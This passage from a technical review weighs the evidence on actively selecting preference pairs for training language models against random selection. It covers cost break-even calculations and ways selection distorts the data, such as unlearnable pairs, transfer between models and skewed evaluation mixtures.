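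| Training | After all selection | During selection | Partial: three training losses, all applied after selection |
| Measure | Four tests of the student | Win rate from the training judge, and seven ability tests | Partial: the lead shrinks without AlpacaEval 2 |

The effect of the selection rule has been isolated better than that of any other factor. In the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, all the rules shared the same prompts, candidates, judge and student, yet some produced more than twice the gain of random selection and others less than half. A negative result for one rule is therefore weak evidence about the others.

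The pool of candidate responses also appears to matter a lot. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to its 15 largest models, the gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017, and with the 15 smallest it was 0.073. DRTS needs bad responses to reject, and strong models produce few. A single student's answers to a prompt probably vary less in quality than those of 30 different models, so any selection rule would have less to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test the student's own answers or rerun random selection on the smaller pools.

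Changing the training loss can nearly remove the advantage of selection. Melikidze and colleagues trained students on the same pairs with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to the DPO loss. DRTS led random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, where the standard deviation between runs was also 0.015. Random pairs with SimPO gave a gain of 0.166, more than DRTS with DPO. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, and DRTS with DPO did better on the other three tests. A team using DPO on random pairs should still try another loss before building a selection system, since changing the loss requires no new labels.

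Oh and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that modern models learn so much in pretraining that they can then learn enough from random pairs of their own responses. This would fit the gains Muldrew and colleagues obtained from a similar rule on older models with about 800 million parameters. But the two experiments also used different tasks and judges, and nobody has varied only the strength of pretraining.

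A more direct test would run DRTS, the entropy-and-gap rule and random selection on each of two sets of candidates, one from the student and one from the 30 models. All six combinations would use the same student, loss and independent judge.

### Which results rest on human labels

Neither of these studies used new human labels. The table shows where the labels came from in the main comparisons between selection and random choice.

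| Study | Source of the labels | Result of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People, in an existing dataset | No significant gain |
| Zhao and Jun | People, in an existing dataset | More accurate reward models |
| *Subspace Inference* (control tasks) | A simulator, then crowd workers | A gain with the simulator, none with the crowd |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Higher win rates |
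| Dwaracherla and colleagues | A reward model | Far fewer labels needed |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models | More accurate reward models |
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model | Part of a tenfold saving |
| Melikidze and colleagues | A language model | Large gains with two rules under DPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

None of the language-model experiments in the table paid people to label both a selected set and a random set of the same size. Asghari and colleagues also had no independent judge, because the same simulator supplied the labels and measured the win rate. But they report that a larger reward head didn't help the versions without directed exploration, which makes it more likely that choosing pairs produced some of the saving in labels.

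Experiments that hide the labels of an existing human dataset and reveal them on request may understate how useful selection is. Margatina and Aletras (2023) argue in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that such experiments might give only a lower bound on selection's effectiveness with real data. One likely reason is that the selection rule can choose only among pairs that somebody has already picked for labelling.

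An AI judge can have the opposite effect, because it applies one standard more consistently than a group of people does. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested this difference on control tasks. Its simulated labeller always chose the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward. With those labels, choosing examples to maximise the expected information from each label beat random selection for every uncertainty method tested. With labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted people's choices well, and choosing examples this way did not beat random selection for any of them. The paper suggests that the crowd's labels may have mixed several conflicting preferences.

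An AI judge may also disagree with people about which response is better. On AlpacaEval 2 data, the judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people 62.7% of the time. Even a judge that does well on a benchmark can supply poor training labels. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for Melikidze and colleagues' judge, but students trained on the Skywork model's scores did much worse in early experiments than those trained with the chosen judge.

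DRTS and DeltaUCB might lose less than other rules when human labels replace AI labels, because they favour pairs with a large difference in quality, and people usually agree on those. But an AI judge can usually label those pairs too, so the strongest results for selection come from pairs that hardly need human labels. It is still unknown whether selection saves labels on questions of taste, tact or specialist knowledge, where AI judges are less reliable.

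### When selection pays for itself

Selection is worth its cost if the labels it saves would have cost more than the extra computing and the work of setting it up. The break-even price of a label is

break-even price = (extra computing + set-up cost) / labels saved

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a team selects 10,000 pairs from a 30-model pool. At the speed Melikidze and colleagues achieved, about 3,000 responses per GPU-hour, generating 300,000 candidates takes 100 GPU-hours, and the selection loop takes another 5. If random selection would need 60,000 pairs, generating two responses for each would take 40 GPU-hours. Selection therefore uses about 65 more GPU-hours, which cost $196, but needs 50,000 fewer labels, so it saves money if a label costs more than 0.4 cents.

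At $1 per human label, the team saves almost $50,000. With an AI judge, it loses money because the 50,000 labels saved would have cost only $100, less than the cost of selecting the examples. This assumes the same GPU price, at which scoring the two responses in a pair costs about 0.2 cents.

This calculation assumes the sixfold saving and ignores the cost of building the system. Asghari and colleagues put the improvement in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, and the gains can be smaller. The table keeps 10,000 selected pairs and adds an illustrative $20,000 for engineering and tuning.

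| Random pairs needed for the same result | Labels saved | Break-even price, computing only | Break-even price with $20,000 of set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | None | None |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | $0.29 | $20.29 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | $0.06 | $4.06 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | $0.03 | $2.03 |
| 60,000 | 50,000 | $0.004 | $0.40 |

At $1 per label, a sixfold saving covers the set-up cost, but a twofold saving doesn't. At $10 per expert label, even a 1.5-fold saving is enough. A team that plans several projects can split the set-up cost among them if the same settings work for each.

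In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, active selection added 172 seconds per cycle, which costs about 14 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. If a cycle yields 64 labels, that is 0.2 cents per label. At $1 per human label, the selection rule would have to reduce the number of labels by only about 0.2% to cover its computing cost. For a team that buys human labels, the extra time hardly matters, and the objection to this rule is that it gives no consistent gain.

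A team can run a pilot to measure how many labels selection saves. It might have people label 1,000 selected pairs and 1,000 random ones, then train students on growing portions of each set. If students trained on 500 selected pairs perform as well as those trained on 1,000 random ones, selection halves the number of labels needed to reach that performance. The team can train the final student on both sets, so no labels are wasted. It can run the pilot with an existing uncertainty model and a few hundred candidate prompts per batch, and build the rest of the system only if the selected pairs give better results.

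## How selection distorts the data, and what to check

Selection can save labels, but it produces an unusual dataset, whose pairs may be more confusing, more contested or more one-sided than pairs drawn from users' actual requests. Researchers have measured some of the resulting faults in preference learning. Others are known only from classification, or follow from how the selection rules work.

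### Pairs that no label can help with

If some of a team's prompts are garbled or have no answer, the reward model can't predict which response people will prefer, so a rule that selects uncertain examples sends these prompts to the labellers. The labellers' choices are close to random, so the reward model stays uncertain and the next round selects more prompts like them. A good estimate of model uncertainty would exclude these prompts because the uncertainty comes from label noise, but the available estimates are often poor.

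Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this pattern in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. They tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets, and the methods mostly did no better than random selection. To find out why, they trained a model on all the examples and recorded the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25 to 30% of the questions, the probability stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required reading text in the picture or outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car. The selection methods chose the low-probability questions first, and easier ones only as those ran low.

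When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the examples, mostly unlearnable ones, selection needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice. Removing a tenth helped much less. But they needed labels for the whole pool to identify the unlearnable examples, so a team still buying labels can't copy the procedure.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that preference data also contain pairs that harm training. They ran DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, then repeated this with other splits. A high loss means that the policy tends to rank a pair wrongly even after training on thousands of others. DPO on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest losses gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model a length-corrected win rate of 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1% for DPO on the full dataset. For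 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 24.9% and 18.2%. The labels came from an AI judge, and the experiment didn't test whether selection rules favour the harmful pairs.

Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason these pairs do harm. Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in another dataset, which didn't help. This is weak evidence, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would make three quarters wrong. Their more convincing test used a reward model to find and reverse labels that looked wrong, which raised the length-corrected win rates by less than a point.

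The result seems to conflict with Muldrew and colleagues' finding that a policy learns quickly from pairs it ranks confidently but wrongly. Both may hold, because a policy can correct an error it makes before seeing any relevant labels but may lack the capacity to correct one that remains after thousands of labels. A team can tell these errors apart by checking whether new labels on one kind of prompt reduce the loss on held-out pairs of that kind. If 50 labels make no difference, the selection rule should stop choosing that kind of prompt. Labellers also need a way to mark a pair as impossible to judge, which catches garbled prompts immediately.

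### Labels chosen for a different model

Labelled data usually stay in use after the model that helped select them has been replaced, so they end up training a different model from the one they were selected with. A team that selects pairs with a large model and trains a small one on the labels has this mismatch from the start.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, had one text classifier select training examples and then trained a different type of classifier on them. Selection beat random choice in 60.9% of comparisons when the same model selected the examples and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when a different model learned from them. On customer reviews, for example, one network reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples but 71.5% with the same number selected by another network. The problem depends on the task, since examples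 selected for recognising names in text transferred well between models.

Later language models transfer selected data more reliably. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested 72 transfers of selected data between BERT and two similar models in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*. Over the whole learning curve, the selected examples were significantly worse than random ones in 17 cases and better in 40. From 500 labels onwards, they were worse in 5 and better in 56, so the risk was greatest when there were few labels. Selecting by uncertainty alone accounted for 11 of the 17 bad transfers, while BADGE, a method that also seeks variety, accounted for two. The researchers suggest that models agree more about where the boundary between classes lies than about which single example is most uncertain.

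*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* again provides the best evidence on preference data. Pairs that were hard for one model were generally hard for others with 2 to 9 billion parameters. When a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs by difficulty, a 7-billion-parameter student gained slightly less than it did from its own ranking. But larger models could use more of the hard pairs. According to curves fitted to the results, the best share of the data to train on was about 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 81% for one with 14 billion.

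If both models ranked 10,000 pairs in the same order, the larger one would do best with the easiest 8,100 and the smaller one with the easiest 6,400. If the smaller model were then trained on the larger one's selection, 1,700 of those pairs (21%) would be too hard for it. A 1-billion-parameter student would probably have to leave out more. This is an inference, because Gao, Li and colleagues tested only the transfer from a smaller model to a larger one.

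Labels that work well with one training method can also work badly with another. Melikidze and colleagues got both their best DPO student and their worst reward model from the fixed pairing of two Qwen models. That pairing also did much worse with the IPO and SimPO losses. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that its selection method helped DPO more than it helped reward models, and attributes this to measuring difficulty with DPO's implicit rewards.

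The format of the selected data can make it hard to reuse with another training method. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) selected 1,871 single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable, for a method that doesn't need pairs. DPO needs one response of each kind for the same prompt, and the selected set yielded only 742 such pairs. Keeping all the candidate responses, including those that weren't selected, makes it easier to build new pairs later.

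A new student may also do badly because its training settings are wrong. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that DPO settings do not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. A team should retune the learning rate and β for both selected and random labels before blaming selection. If the selected labels still do worse than the random ones, the new student, or a model of similar size, should choose the next batch.

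### Accuracy on the wrong mixture of requests

Suppose a team has 9,000 everyday requests and 1,000 legal questions as candidate prompts, matching the proportions in its users' requests. The reward model's predictions are less certain for legal questions, so the rule selects 400 everyday requests and 600 legal questions. The team then uses part of the selected set to compare two reward models.

| | Everyday requests | Legal questions | Accuracy on the selected set | Accuracy on users' requests |
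|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 80% | 60% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Reward model B | 76% | 72% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

B appears to be 5.6 points better, but it is 2.4 points worse on the requests users send. The safest remedy is to set aside a random sample of prompts before selection begins and to draw the two responses for each prompt at random. The team labels these pairs but never trains on them or uses them to adjust the selection rule. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2 points, which is too large to separate A from B reliably, but the sample would usually prevent the team from thinking that B is far ahead.

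The team can also correct the results from the selected set by giving each pair a weight:

weight = 1 / (the pair's chance of selection)

An everyday prompt had a chance of 400 in 9,000, so it gets a weight of 22.5. A legal prompt had a chance of 600 in 1,000 and gets a weight of 1.67. The weighted accuracy of A is then

(400 × 22.5 × 0.80 + 600 × 1.67 × 0.60) / 10,000 = 78%

which is the correct figure. The correction has a price, because a few heavily weighted everyday pairs largely determine the result. The 1,000 selected labels measure accuracy only about as precisely as 500 random ones would.

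The calculation also assumes that the program drew prompts at random within each kind. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs never selects the others, and no weight can make up for missing pairs. The program can avoid this by drawing pairs with a probability that rises with their score, and recording that probability.

Weighting during training is a separate decision. Jelenić and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that the bias introduced by selection helps deep networks but hurts simpler models. A team should therefore use weights in training only if they improve results on the random sample.

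In preference learning, some selection rules, such as choosing prompts by preference variance, directly change the mixture of examples. This shift did not distort Guo and colleagues' test scores, because they evaluated their models on separate benchmarks, but it could distort the scores of a team that tests on its own selected pairs.

### Errors the rule never asks about

Suppose the longer answer wins in most of the first 100 labelled pairs because it happens to be more complete. The reward model may then give longer answers a 97% chance of winning. A rule that selects pairs with uncertain predictions would skip pairs in which the longer answer is just padded, so the error can persist through later rounds of labelling.

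Experiments with human labels support parts of this account. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement within an ensemble predicted its errors poorly, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of an ensemble could share the same fault. Neither study tracked a confident error through repeated rounds of selection, so we don't know how long such errors last.

The remedy is to include random pairs in each batch and count how often people contradict the reward model's confident predictions. Suppose the team labels 100 random pairs, and the reward model is 97% sure of the result for 60 of them. If that confidence is justified, people should contradict about two of the 60, and there is only about a 1% chance that they will contradict six or more. If the model is completely wrong about five of the 60, they should contradict six or seven. The team should then read the contradicted pairs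 and label more like them, regardless of the reward model's estimated uncertainty.

### Fewer labels but slower ones

Two nearly equal answers probably take longer to compare than a good answer and a bad one. Rules that select close pairs may therefore save less labour than the number of labels suggests. The saving in working time is

saving in hours = (random labels × minutes per random pair) / (selected labels × minutes per selected pair)

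If 1,000 selected pairs replace 2,000 random ones, people judge half as many pairs. But if, for illustration, a random pair takes three minutes to judge and a selected pair takes five, the total time falls only from 100 hours to 83, a factor of 1.2. Gleave and Irving assume five minutes for every comparison. At that rate, one person working full time would need about four years to make 100,000 comparisons.

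Labels on close pairs are also noisier. If 75% of people prefer the better response, a single label is right 75% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, a majority vote needs 11 people to be right as often. The model learns less from noisier labels, although training doesn't need a reliable verdict on every pair. *Same Words, Different Judgments* measured this drop in agreement, but the effect on time is an inference.

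Paying people per label encourages them to rush through difficult pairs. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but ended up with a model that just copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues thought that labellers under time pressure had preferred copied text because they could easily tell it was accurate.

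A team can measure both effects by mixing random and selected pairs in one queue, without telling the labellers which are which. It can then record the time spent on each pair and have two people judge some pairs of each type. Paying labellers by the hour removes the incentive to rush. If selection turns out not to save labelling hours, a rule that favours pairs with clearer gaps may work better, although an AI judge can often label those pairs.

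### Whose preferences count

People may disagree about a pair because they want different things. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer blunt criticism of a poem, 30% prefer gentle criticism, and one candidate pair in ten offers that choice. Among 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs, about 100 will be on these contested pairs, and about 70 of those will favour blunt criticism. If selecting for uncertainty raises the contested share to half, about 500 labels will be on contested pairs and 350 will favour blunt criticism. The student then learns more firmly to be blunt, and it matters more who the labellers are.

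A rule that favours large reward gaps has the opposite effect and will mostly skip the contested pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 70 to 30 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, compared with 2.9 for a 95 to 5 split. The student's behaviour on the contested pairs will then depend on its earlier training and on how it generalises from other labels, and may suit neither group.

The closest measurement comes from *Less Data, Better Alignment*, which selects examples using several AI evaluators. After a change to the evaluators or their instructions, the new selection overlapped the original by 71 to 85%, and scores on three benchmarks barely changed. But benchmark scores average over all users, so a student model could keep the same score while serving one group better and another worse. The group weights that Ding and colleagues tested on synthetic preferences had a similar side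 effect.

To check for this with human labellers, a team needs to know who gave each label and, with consent, which relevant group each labeller belongs to. It can then compare the reward model's accuracy across groups on the random sample. If accuracy falls for one group, the team can reserve labels for that group. On contested subjects, it can also train the language model to ask users what they want.

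### What to monitor

Some failures also happen without selection. Oh and colleagues, for example, saw abilities collapse with random pairs. To tell whether selection caused a fault, a team therefore needs to compare its student with one trained on random pairs.

It should also repeat the comparison as labels accumulate. Lowell and colleagues found that an early advantage for selection did not reliably predict a later one. Zhao and Jun tested a rule based on Fisher information, which also did well at first but less well later.

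| Quantity | Warning sign | Response | Evidence for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss for each kind of prompt, and pairs marked impossible to judge | More labels of one kind don't reduce its loss | Repair those prompts or stop selecting them | Harmful pairs measured in preference data; rules that favour them measured in visual question answering |
| Results for the new student with selected and with random labels | Selected labels do worse, even after retuning | Select the next batch with the new student and seek more variety | Transfer between models measured mainly in classification; transfer between training methods measured in preference data |
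| Accuracy on the selected set and on a random sample | The two sets rank models differently | Use the random sample, or weight the selected pairs | Inferred from the selection rules and from classification |
| Confident predictions that random labels contradict | More contradictions than the predictions imply | Label more pairs like the contradicted ones | Poor uncertainty estimates and shared errors measured in preference data; their persistence inferred |
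| Minutes per pair and agreement between labellers | Selected pairs are slower and more disputed | Measure savings in hours, pay by the hour and consider clearer pairs | Lower agreement measured in preference data; extra time inferred |
| Accuracy for each group of users | One group loses accuracy compared with random selection | Reserve labels for that group | Measured with AI evaluators and synthetic preferences; inferred for people |
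| Lead over random selection at several label counts | The lead shrinks or reverses | Return to random pairs or change the rule | Measured in classification and on human preference data |
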